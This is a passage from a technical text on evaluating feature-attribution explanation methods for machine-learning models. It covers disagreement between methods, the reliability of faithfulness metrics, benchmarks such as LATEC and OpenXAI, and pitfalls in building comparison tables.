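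The experiments compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. Two were tabular: COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants, labelled low or high risk by a commercial algorithm) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, 20 features). The other two were news sentences sorted by topic and the ImageNet photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-18, an image network. For methods that use sampling, the researchers either raised the sample size until the explanations stopped changing much or set it far above the recommended level, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

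On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently agreed less. The four methods split the same way on a linear model, where only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply the slopes by the feature values. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several predictions, meaning that one method tended to rank features high that the other ranked low.

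Rank agreement fell as k increased. Chance cannot explain this, because the expected rank agreement of random rankings of n features is 1/n whatever the value of k. The methods therefore agreed more about the top few features than about the ones below them, which is reassuring for people who read only the top of the list. Rank agreement was also lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, but some of the difference comes from German Credit having more features, which lowers the chance level from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05.

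The methods disagreed more on the news sentences. Rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, compared with 0.113 for KernelSHAP. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other when they scored whole image regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. An image has a few regions but tens of thousands of pixels, many of which hardly matter, so small differences can scramble a pixel ranking without changing which part of the picture stands out.

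The methods disagreed about as much on the neural network as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so methods make different errors. But correct attributions can also differ more on a complex model, because a feature's effect depends more on how each method alters the input.

### What agreement and disagreement can establish

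When two methods estimate the same quantity, disagreement is strong evidence of error. If two Shapley estimators use the same model, baseline and value function, and one gives a feature 0.6 while the other gives it 0.2, at least one of them is wrong by 0.2 or more. In general, if two estimates differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more. A second estimator is therefore a useful check on whether the evaluation budget is large enough when exact values are unavailable.

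Agreement between two estimates does not show that they are correct, because both can be wrong in the same way. If both estimators fill absent features from the same unsuitable baseline, more sampling will bring their estimates closer together without correcting the baseline.

Methods that compute different quantities can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the three-feature example, leave-one-out removal and gradient times input both assign zero importance to x₁ and x₂, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both assign them the same importance as x₃. Each method correctly computes its own quantity, so the result of a majority vote would depend on how many methods of each kind the user included.

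The 0.90 correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs is weak confirmation for a similar reason. On the same image regions, the two methods differ mainly in how they weight the altered images, so their agreement is evidence that the weighting made little difference there. Both could still be wrong if the regions were poorly chosen or the grey patch was out of distribution.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model for agreement between explanation methods as well as for its normal task, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. This could be useful if the training makes the model simpler around typical inputs. But once agreement has been a training target, it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right. The paper sensibly treats explanations as one of several signals for debugging and validating a model.

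### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of what people do when methods conflict. The 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, included 12 people from the earlier interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network, with the pairs chosen for their strong disagreement, and said which explanation in each pair they would rely on.

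About two thirds of the responses described the explanations as mostly or completely disagreeing. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7.0%. In 33% of cases they chose a method because they considered it inherently better, for example because it had better theory or was more recent. In 32% they chose the explanation that matched their intuition better, and in 23% they preferred LIME or SHAP because the data were tabular.

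Better theory is a reason to prefer a method only if its axioms fit the question, and a recent publication date is hardly a reason. Choosing by intuition is riskier, because it favours explanations that hide a model's faults. In the newsgroup example, a user who preferred a more sensible-looking explanation would have kept a classifier that recognised atheism by the word "Posting". When gradient times input highlighted only age and race, one participant avoided this mistake by treating the result as a possible sign of bias in the data instead of dismissing the method.

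The study's most quoted figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve disagreements, refers to 12 of the 14 people who had encountered disagreements in their own work, out of 19 who answered the question. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and the other two proposed using a measure of faithfulness to decide. With so few people, recruited partly from explainability groups, the percentage is a rough guide, though even specialists had no settled procedure.

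### Agreement among measures

Anyone who uses a faithfulness measure to choose between methods must also choose the measure, because the measures can disagree too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) was an early study of this problem. It borrowed its approach from psychological testing, where the thing being measured also can't be observed directly, and treated each image as an examiner grading several attribution methods.

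One of their checks asks whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. It uses Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means that the rankings look random. A second check correlates the scores that different attribution methods receive across images. A third correlates the scores that different measures give to the same maps, to see whether they capture the same property.

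Tomsett and colleagues applied the checks to a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. They measured faithfulness by removing pixels in order of importance, in reverse order, and one at a time, and replacing them with either the average colour or random colours. The scores varied widely between images and depended on these choices, and the measures did not appear to all measure the same property. They concluded that rankings of methods by such measures can be untrustworthy.

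A measure can be valid even when this α is low, although they describe reliability as a requirement for validity. If one method were more faithful on half the images and another on the other half, a perfect measure would rank them correctly every time and α would still be about 0. A low α does mean that the average ranking is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image, whether because the measure is unreliable or because the most faithful method really does vary between images.

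Scoring explanations known to be worthless is a more direct test of a measure. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine real methods with three such maps: random numbers, the output of an edge detector, and a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. None of the faithfulness measures consistently ranked all three worthless maps near the bottom. On ResNet-50, pixel flipping (a version of deletion) and selectivity (which removes whole patches) gave the random map a good rank.

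The bright spot is the weakest of the three tests because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a central spot may cover the pixels that matter by luck. The random map doesn't have this advantage, and its good ranking may come from the measures themselves. Removing scattered pixels produces speckled images unlike those the network was trained on, which can lower its confidence whatever the pixels contained.

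Stassin and colleagues found no pair of faithfulness measures that correlated significantly on every combination of network and dataset. The correlations also depended on the baseline. With a white baseline, Kendall's tau was −0.67 between pixel flipping and a monotonicity measure, which checks whether the output keeps rising as increasingly important pixels are added. The two measures therefore put only about one pair of methods in six in the same order. With random values drawn from each image's own range, the correlation was −0.01. Only selectivity ranked the methods almost the same way whatever the baseline, but its ranking may still be wrong, since it gave random maps good scores.

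### LATEC and DocXEval

The largest comparison of this kind is LATEC, a benchmark from Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It applies 20 measures to 17 attribution methods. Eleven of the measures are for faithfulness, six for robustness (whether an explanation stays the same after a small change to the input) and three for complexity (whether an explanation concentrates on few features). The data are photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds (sets of points in space that describe an object's shape). LATEC uses three datasets and three model architectures for each kind of data.

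Not every method works on every model. Three of the 17 methods use attention weights and so need a transformer, and the three GradCAM methods are absent from the point-cloud results. That leaves 378 valid combinations of method, model and dataset, or 7,560 in total across the benchmark's 20 measures.

To quantify disagreement, Klein and colleagues examined how much a method's rank varied across all the measures of the same property. If every measure ranked 17 methods at random, the variance of a method's ranks would be (17² − 1)/12 = 24, or a standard deviation of 4.9 places. They used Levene's test, which compares variances, to test whether the actual variance was smaller than that, at a significance level of 0.1.

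On images, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of GradCAM that does not use gradients), the variance of their ranks was significantly smaller than random in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass such a test about 10% of the time, so 27% is a little better than chance. The other rankings were not necessarily random, because a test on 11 ranks, or on only three for complexity, can easily miss real agreement. Methods at the very top or bottom also pass more easily than those in the middle, because their ranks have less room to vary.

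These are some of the faithfulness ranks on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. The last column is the average over all 11 faithfulness measures.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Infidelity | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 4.8 |
| LRP attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 7.5 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 12.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 16 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 17 | 14.3 |
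| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 14.7 |

LRP ranked first of 17 methods on sufficiency but 11th or lower on each of the other ten measures, so a researcher who reported only sufficiency could present it as the best. LRP attention, which combines LRP with a transformer's attention weights, came last on sufficiency and first on three other measures. The agreement about KernelSHAP is mostly that it did badly on images. LIME also did badly on images, but it had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds, 5.2 out of 14. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to the dimension of the data and to the difficulty of dividing images and volumes into suitable regions.

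The three complexity measures hardly disagreed, yet they ranked GradCAM-style maps as more complex than noisy, pixel-level maps. Most people would say the opposite, because GradCAM usually marks one compact area. Klein and colleagues say this happens because all three measures treat every pixel separately and ignore whether the important pixels are next to one another. This shared flaw also explains why the measures agree.

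Duplicated rankings can also distort an average. On the volume data, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and a monotonicity measure ranked all 17 methods in the same order. Most of those ranks also follow the order in which the benchmark lists the methods. LIME to GradCAM rank 3 to 8, and DeepLIFT to raw attention rank 13 to 16. A plausible explanation is that the scores were almost tied and the software sorted them by position. Without these three measures, DeepLIFT moves from fifth to first by average faithfulness rank, ahead of Expected Gradients.

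Klein and colleagues recommend trying Expected Gradients, which the Captum library calls GradientSHAP, first, especially when a single baseline is hard to choose. They report that it was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. Their table supports this for images, where it had the best average robustness rank (4.2), and to some extent for volumes. On point clouds, it ranked near the middle of the 14 places, averaging 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness. Robustness is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a map that never changes is perfectly robust. Stassin and colleagues' fixed bright spot got the best possible score on two of their three robustness measures.

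In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of comparison to models that use text, page layout and image together to read documents such as forms and invoices. They tested 13 methods with 17 measures on eight datasets and four models. Several faithfulness measures correlated moderately to strongly with one another, as did several complexity measures. They judged monotonicity unreliable, along with the version of infidelity that adds random noise to the input. Overall, they found occlusion to be the most faithful and interpretable method.

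Part of this better agreement may come from how DocXEval prepares the attributions. It adds up the scores within each word and each image patch before testing them, so gradient methods and removal methods are compared on the same units. It also compares possible baselines by replacing 10% to 80% of the features at random and checking how well the model still performs. In LATEC, where occlusion did much worse, some methods produced finer maps than others.

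However, occlusion's win should be treated with some caution, because removal tests favour a method that removes the same groups of features as the test does and replaces them with the same baseline.

### Whether costlier methods earn their cost

DeepSHAP, or DeepLIFT SHAP, repeats DeepLIFT for many baselines, so with 100 of them it takes about 100 times as much computation. It is more closely connected to Shapley values than DeepLIFT is, so one might expect it to be worth the extra time.

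Gevaert and colleagues compared the two methods, among many others, on eight image datasets of different sizes. DeepSHAP did not reliably outperform DeepLIFT, and which methods did best depended on the dataset. LATEC's faithfulness ranks, averaged over its 11 measures, point the same way:

| Data | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT SHAP | Methods ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 7.5 | 4.8 | 17 |
| Volumes | 7.2 | 9.4 | 17 |
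| Point clouds | 5.8 | 8.2 | 14 |

The extra baselines coincided with a better rank on images and a worse rank on the other two kinds of data. The two benchmarks show that a stronger theoretical link to Shapley values does not guarantee a better score on the measures people use to choose a method. They do not show that DeepSHAP is less accurate at estimating Shapley values, because faithfulness measures do not test that.

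Gevaert and colleagues warn that results from one dataset may not carry over to another, while Klein and colleagues found similar rankings across datasets of the same kind. The choice of datasets probably explains much of this difference. Gevaert and colleagues deliberately varied image size, and Klein and colleagues expect rankings to transfer only between data of similar size and character. Stassin and colleagues found large changes even between two networks on the same photographs, so testing on the intended model is safer than relying on either result.

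Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend running a benchmark for each use, which takes additional computation. Deletion and insertion need one model run per removal step. The team removed at most 15% of the pixels to limit out-of-distribution effects. Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed pixels' attributions. It needs one model run per set. Gevaert and colleagues proposed a version that removes whole segments of the image, which gave a clearer signal on large images.

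Robustness measures take far more computation because they rerun the attribution method on altered inputs. With ten altered copies of each image, Integrated Gradients at 50 steps needs 500 gradient calculations per image. Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours, with five jobs running in parallel on a GPU, to score one slow method on one robustness measure with ten copies. A user choosing between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP can avoid most of this computation by comparing them on a few hundred typical inputs with a removal measure suited to the purpose, and using DeepSHAP's extra baselines only if they help.

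### Agreement with experts

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. For GradCAM, the gap was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes. GradCAM also located a condition better when the model was more confident in its prediction.

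A common score for this kind of comparison is intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and a heatmap marks 150, 60 of them inside the outline, the score is 60/190, or 0.32.

Such a score puts GradCAM at a disadvantage on conditions that occupy a small area, because its map starts out as a coarse grid. Suppose each cell of the grid covers 32 by 32 pixels and a nodule measures 20 by 20. If the method marks exactly the right cell, the score is still only 400/1,024, or 0.39. A score this low shows that the map is inadequate for a radiologist who needs the precise outline, but it is weaker evidence that the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

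A heatmap can correctly show what a network relied on and still miss the region a radiologist outlined. Suppose a network learns to recognise a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap marks the tube, the radiologist outlines the lung, and the overlap is zero. The low score is then due to a fault in the network, and a method that marked the lung instead would score high but hide that fault.

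Scoring heatmaps by their overlap with an expert's outline can conflict with their purpose. One use described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* is to let doctors see whether a model has focused on an irrelevant part of the image. A method can do that only if it marks the irrelevant part when the model relies on it. But a heatmap that correctly shows what the model relied on scores well on overlap only when the model relied on the area the expert outlined.

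The correlation with confidence is consistent with the network causing some of the mismatches. The network may be less confident when it has not found the condition, and a faithful map would then highlight a different area. But large, obvious conditions could make the network more confident and also be easier to outline, which could also explain the correlation.

An intervention can help separate the two explanations. The tester replaces the area the radiologist outlined with realistic healthy tissue and runs the network again. If the output falls sharply, the network relies on that area, and a heatmap that doesn't highlight it is incomplete. If the output stays the same, the network can make the same prediction without that area, and the heatmap may be right. But an unchanged output could also mean that the tube and the lung are each enough on their own, so the tester should also remove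 the tube alone and then both together.

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) use a less demanding form of agreement with human labels. They join four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class to be explained (the target class) and two from other classes. Positive attribution counts as correct on the target-class photographs and as an error on the others. If 8 units of positive attribution fall on the target-class photographs and 2 on the others, the method's precision is 0.8, while a random map would score about 0.5.

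The mosaic test only requires the network's evidence for a car to be somewhere in the photographs of cars, even if a person would recognise the car by different parts. This makes it fairer than an expert's outline when the network uses the background. The test still fails if a photograph from another class contains evidence for a car, such as a road. A mosaic is also an unusual input for a network trained on single photographs.

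### Whether attributions help people do a task

An attribution map can match an expert's outline without helping the expert. A radiologist might make better decisions with a crude map that points to a nodule they had overlooked, or worse ones with a polished map that makes a wrong diagnosis look convincing. To test whether attributions help, researchers have to give them to some people and not to others, and compare the two groups' decisions.

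In a 2023 paper, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded that explanations rarely enable complementary performance, in which a person working with a model does better than either would alone. Their conclusion covers explanations in general, so it is only indirect evidence about any particular attribution method.

Measuring the wrong outcome can make a useless explanation look helpful. Suppose a model gives correct yes-or-no advice in 80% of cases, and a user who rejects the advice chooses the opposite answer. The overall accuracy of the decisions is then

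0.8 × (share of correct advice accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong advice rejected).

The figures below are invented to illustrate three possible outcomes:

| What users see | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Advice with a persuasive attribution | 96% | 16% | 80% |
| Advice with a useful attribution | 90% | 60% | 84% |

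The persuasive attribution makes users accept the model's advice more often but leaves their accuracy unchanged, and it makes them worse at catching the model's errors. It would look successful in a study that measured only trust, or only cases in which the model was right. The useful attribution helps users recognise bad advice, which raises the joint accuracy of user and model above the model's own 80%.

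A fair experiment therefore needs a group that sees the model's advice without an attribution, and preferably another that sees a random or edge-detector map. If that map helps as much as the attribution, the benefit probably comes from having something to look at. The experiment should also include enough wrong predictions to measure how often users catch them, and recruit people similar to those who will work with the model.

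Asking users whether they understood an explanation is a poor way to test it. Fresz and colleagues caution that people tend to overestimate their understanding of a model, which distorts the results of user studies. Gevaert and colleagues add that such studies are hard to set up and that their results may not carry over to other datasets. A controlled task avoids part of the overestimation problem because it scores users' decisions rather than their opinions, but a benefit for loan officers would still be weak evidence of a benefit for radiologists. It would also not prove that the attribution was faithful, since a wrong explanation can improve decisions by making people more careful.

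## How to read and build a comparison table

Papers and software documentation usually summarize comparisons of attribution methods in tables. Some tables list properties, such as whether a method needs the model's gradients. Others list scores, such as each method's error on a dataset. A property may hold for every model, but a score applies only to the model, inputs, settings and reference attribution used to compute it.

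### Tables of properties

Chen and colleagues sort 24 Shapley algorithms by how they fill in absent features, how they estimate the values, and whether they are model-agnostic, free of bias and free of variance. Only three, all model-specific, are free of both bias and variance: LinearSHAP, interventional TreeSHAP and Shallow ShapNet, which works only on a specially designed neural network. They list all 15 model-agnostic algorithms as having variance, and all nine algorithms that use a conditional value function as biased.

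A reader can use a comparison table to rule methods out, but the same "yes" or "no" can rest on different kinds of evidence. KernelSHAP is marked "yes" for being unbiased because of a proof about one version and experiments with the original. Multilinear sampling's "yes" applies only if the program draws its probabilities at random, and most programs instead use a fixed grid, which can add bias. SGD-Shapley, which solves KernelSHAP's regression by small successive corrections, approaches the right answer in theory, but it is marked "no" because its bias was high in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

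The table also doesn't show how large a bias is, so readers can't use it to rank methods by accuracy. On the three-feature model, unbiased permutation sampling would need 600 random orders to match the mean squared error of a biased method whose estimates are always off by 0.01.

Calling DeepSHAP "variance-free" means only that it returns the same scores every time for a fixed set of background records. Another random set would give different scores. The documentation for DeepExplainer, SHAP's version of DeepSHAP, recommends 100 to 1,000 records and notes that this random error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

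### What a score is measured against

OpenXAI is a benchmark with public leaderboards for attribution methods on tabular data. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, tested six methods and a random baseline on eight datasets, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each. For the logistic regressions, they use the model's coefficients as the ground truth. These are the results for HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 23 features:

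| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients | Change in output after adding noise to top features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SHAP (KernelSHAP, 500 samples) | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 |

SHAP could get this low score even if it estimated Shapley values accurately, because the score compares each feature's contribution to the output with its coefficient, which is a slope. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5) with a zero baseline, the slopes are (3, 1) and the contributions are (3, 5), so the correct contributions have a rank correlation of −1 with the coefficients.

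Integrated Gradients scores 1.000 because Agarwal and colleagues ran it without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. It therefore returned average slopes, which in a logistic regression are always proportional to the coefficients. With the usual setting, it would have returned contributions and probably scored much closer to SHAP.

The last column also favors methods that report slopes, so it is not independent confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues add noise of the same typical size to each feature, so the features with the largest coefficients change the output most. Both columns therefore suit only a user who wants slopes.

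The leaderboard on OpenXAI's website gives different figures from the paper. For the logistic regression on HELOC, it lists a sign agreement of 0.469 for plain gradients, while the paper reports 1.000. A likely explanation is that the newer results were computed for whichever class the model predicts. In a model with two classes, the slopes for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed. If the reference always uses the same class, every sign is wrong for applicants predicted to be in the other class, and they make up about half of all applicants.

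The paper and the website also use different rules for ranking stability scores, which are logarithms of how much an attribution changes relative to a small change in the input. The paper treats lower scores as better, while the website treats scores closer to zero as better. In one of the website's neural-network tables, Integrated Gradients scores 0.62 and gradient times input scores −1.90, so the website's rule favours Integrated Gradients and the paper's would favour gradient times input. The paper's rule makes more sense, since a lower score means that the attribution changed less.

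SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations* compares seven methods, including random scores, on two tree models. It uses eight measures: computation time, six removal tests and "explanation error", which SHAP's code measures against the model's actual output. Even exact Shapley values can have an explanation error above zero. In the three-feature model, for example, they predict an output of 0.3 when only x₁ is present, but the actual output is 0.6.

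The benchmark measures explanation error by filling absent features with values from the training records. The exact and permutation methods fill them the same way, but the tree method receives no background records, so it computes path-dependent values. A difference between its score and theirs may therefore come from the value function rather than estimation error.

### A close reading of one table

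Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a new attribution method and compares it with four others. AGOP-IxG starts from gradient times input and filters the gradient using gradients from the training data. If gᵢ is the gradient at training record i, the filter is the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ,

which records the directions in which the model's output tends to change. The method drops the directions that contribute least to M, multiplies the gradient g at the new input by the remaining matrix M_K, and computes

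eⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)(gM_K)ⱼ,

where x̄ⱼ is the training mean. It then takes absolute values and scales them to add up to 1.

On a linear model, the filter doesn't change the result, because the gradient is the same for every record. On other models, it gives more weight to features that matter for many records. Suppose x₁ always has a slope of 1, while x₂ has a slope of 5 for one record in a thousand and 0 for the rest. At one of the rare records, the filter turns the slopes (1, 5) into about (1.03, 0.13). If both features are the same distance from their means, x₂'s share falls from 83% to 11%. The filter could therefore hide an unusual but decisive reason for refusing a loan.

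Katakam tested the methods on three synthetic tasks with 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of the same five features, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The other 15 features are irrelevant. The table gives averages over four runs, each with a new dataset and network. The times are for about 1,000 predictions.

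| Method | Spearman correlation | Share of top five features found | Attribution on irrelevant features | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.095 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 15.04 |
| SHAP (DeepExplainer) | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 | 32.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 | 1.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.01 |

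AGOP-IxG also had the highest Spearman correlation on the other two tasks. It scored 0.516 against 0.511 for SHAP on a task with squares, sines and products, and 0.534 against 0.466 on a task made up mostly of products.

**The scale.** A correlation of 0.707 is better than it looks. The reference gives all 15 irrelevant features a score of exactly zero, so they tie. A trained network almost always gives them slightly different scores, which lowers the correlation even if the five relevant features are in perfect order. If t of n features tie at zero in the reference, the highest correlation such a method can reach is

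√[ 1 − (t³ − t)/(n³ − n) ].

For 15 of 20 features, the limit is 0.76. On the task with squares and sines, each class score depends on only two or three features. This lowers the limit to 0.52 or 0.62 if the reference uses one class's formula, as it does in the linear task. The fall from 0.707 to 0.516 is therefore not evidence that AGOP-IxG's explanations got worse.

Katakam calculates the reference as gradient times input, applied to the formula that generated the labels. AGOP-IxG has almost the same form, including the baseline and the absolute values. The choice of form makes little difference on the linear task, but it can reverse a ranking when the formula multiplies features together. For x₁x₂ + x₃ at the input (1, 1, 0.8) with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives (1, 1, 0.8) and ranks x₃ last, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and rank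 it first.

This favours AGOP-IxG over SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but it can't explain why AGOP-IxG also beats plain gradient times input, which has the same form. The filter must account for that lead, although it may help for the wrong reason. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks classified every training record correctly but only about 85% of new ones, because random noise determined some of the labels. To fit those labels, the networks had to learn something other than the formula, and they may have used the irrelevant features to tell records apart. Attribution to those features would then be correct, and a filter that removed it would raise the score but make the explanation less faithful. To test this, one could shuffle the values of the 15 irrelevant features among the test records and measure how much the networks' outputs change.

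The labels also don't determine how much credit each feature deserves. Suppose two classes have the scores 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. Which score is higher depends only on the sign of x₂, so a classifier can be perfect without using x₁. Yet at (1, 1) the reference for the first class gives x₁ two thirds of the credit.

The SHAP row tests DeepExplainer with 200 background records, not exact Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues list its method, DeepSHAP, as biased. DeepExplainer's running time grows in proportion to the number of background records. By default it also explains every output, although Katakam scores only the predicted class. If Katakam used that default, halving the background records and explaining one class instead of three could cut the time from 33 seconds to between 5 and 6. AGOP-IxG would still be over 50 times as fast.

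LIME used 1,000 altered inputs per prediction. The default in DIANNA, a library that runs LIME, is 5,000 (*Source code for lime_tabular*), which would take longer but might be more accurate. LIME's documentation also describes a cap on the number of features in an explanation. Katakam doesn't report what cap was used, and a cap below 20 would set some scores to zero.

AGOP-IxG's lead over LIME on the linear task is too small to establish which is more accurate. The difference in correlation is 0.011, and the standard deviations over the four runs are 0.027 and 0.041. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

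√(0.027²/4 + 0.041²/4) = 0.025.

The lead over SHAP is 0.065, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is better evidence but still comes from only four runs.

AGOP-IxG has to calculate a gradient for each of 4,000 training records before it can produce any attributions, and Katakam doesn't state whether the reported times include this step. Gradient times input took 0.01 seconds for about 1,000 gradients, so the extra step probably takes about 0.04 seconds and would not change the speed ranking. It could matter much more on a large model. At 10 milliseconds per gradient, calculating gradients for a million training records would take nearly three hours without batching.

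Katakam also ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, on two real datasets. The task in Adult is to predict income, and the task in Credit is to predict whether a cardholder will default. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, from 0 to 50%, and lower is better. Dividing the area by 0.5 gives the average accuracy over that range.

| Method | Adult, area | Adult, average accuracy | Credit, area | Credit, average accuracy |
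|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 78.8% | 0.3813 | 76.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 78.8% | 0.3834 | 76.7% |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 79.0% | 0.3743 | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 79.5% | 0.3755 | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 80.1% | 0.3787 | 75.7% |
| No loss of accuracy | 0.4075 | 81.5% | 0.3870 | 77.4% |

AGOP-IxG comes last on Adult, where the methods rank in nearly the reverse of their order on the linear task. Katakam considers the differences negligible because all five areas lie within 0.0065 of one another, about 1.7% of the total. The total is the wrong scale, since the area would be zero only if the network were always wrong. The loss of accuracy is a better scale. Integrated Gradients lowered average accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and AGOP-IxG by 1.4, a gap of more than six times its standard error.

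The ROAR results don't refute the synthetic ones, because ROAR as Katakam runs it removes the same features from every record. It therefore tests an average ranking, whereas the synthetic tasks test individual explanations. ROAR also has the weaknesses of retraining. Without a random ranking for comparison, the table can't support Katakam's conclusion that all five methods find comparably important features. Overall, AGOP-IxG is a fast method worth trying when many features are irrelevant to every prediction, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is more accurate than SHAP on real data.

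### How combining scores can decide the winner

Many tables combine several measures into one overall score. A common way is to rescale each column so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then average the columns:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst).

Suppose method A scores 0.80 and 0.50 on two measures, and method B scores 0.70 and 0.60. Higher is better on both. Each method leads by 0.10 on one measure, and both average 0.65. After rescaling, the winner depends on a third method, C, that nobody would choose:

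| C's scores | A, rescaled | B, rescaled | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0) | 1.00, 0.83 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0.40) | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.88, 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

If C scores very badly on one measure, its score stretches that column's scale and shrinks the gap between A and B there. The other measure then determines the result.

SHAP's benchmark plot rescales its measures in this way but sorts the methods by explanation error alone, without averaging the measures. Random scores do so much worse than the other methods that the rest appear close together, so the notebook repeats the plot without the random scores. The second plot makes small differences visible, but a reader who judged the methods by their average height could reach different conclusions from the two plots.

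Averaging ranks, as LATEC does, can also make the order of A and B depend on C. With either version of C in the table, A and B tie on average rank. If C scores (0.75, 0.40) instead, it comes between them on the first measure, and A beats B with an average rank of 1.5 against 2. Ranks also ignore the size of differences, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.3.

Publishing unscaled scores in separate columns, with their uncertainty, avoids these problems. If an application needs a single score, its users should fix the weights before they see the results, for example by deciding that 0.01 on one measure counts as much as 0.02 on another. Adding other methods to the table then doesn't change the comparison between A and B.

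The reported uncertainty should cover whatever could change in a new study. Agarwal and colleagues report standard errors of 0.00 or 0.01 for the HELOC correlations over 1,000 applicants. These errors reflect the choice of applicants, but not the effect of retraining the model or of using contributions instead of slopes as the reference. Either change could affect the correlations far more. Because each method explains the same inputs, the best way to compare two methods is to subtract their scores on each input, average the differences and report the standard error of that average.

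### Accuracy and time together

Time is particularly hard to combine with accuracy, because the result depends on whether the scale uses seconds or their logarithm. On Katakam's linear task, Integrated Gradients is slightly more accurate than gradient times input but about 200 times slower. If both columns run from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, their averages are:

| Time scale | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input |
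|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of seconds | 0.28 | 0.50 |

On a linear scale in seconds, both methods are close to the fast end because SHAP's 33 seconds stretches the range. A logarithmic scale spreads out the fast methods, and gradient times input comes out ahead.

A better approach is to mark every method that another method beats on both accuracy and computation time. On the linear task, AGOP-IxG has a higher correlation than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients and is faster than all three, so those three are marked. Gradient times input is left unmarked because it is the fastest. Choosing between it and AGOP-IxG means judging whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra time, but doesn't require rescaling either measure. Adding another method may rule out one of the two, but it can't change how they compare with each other.

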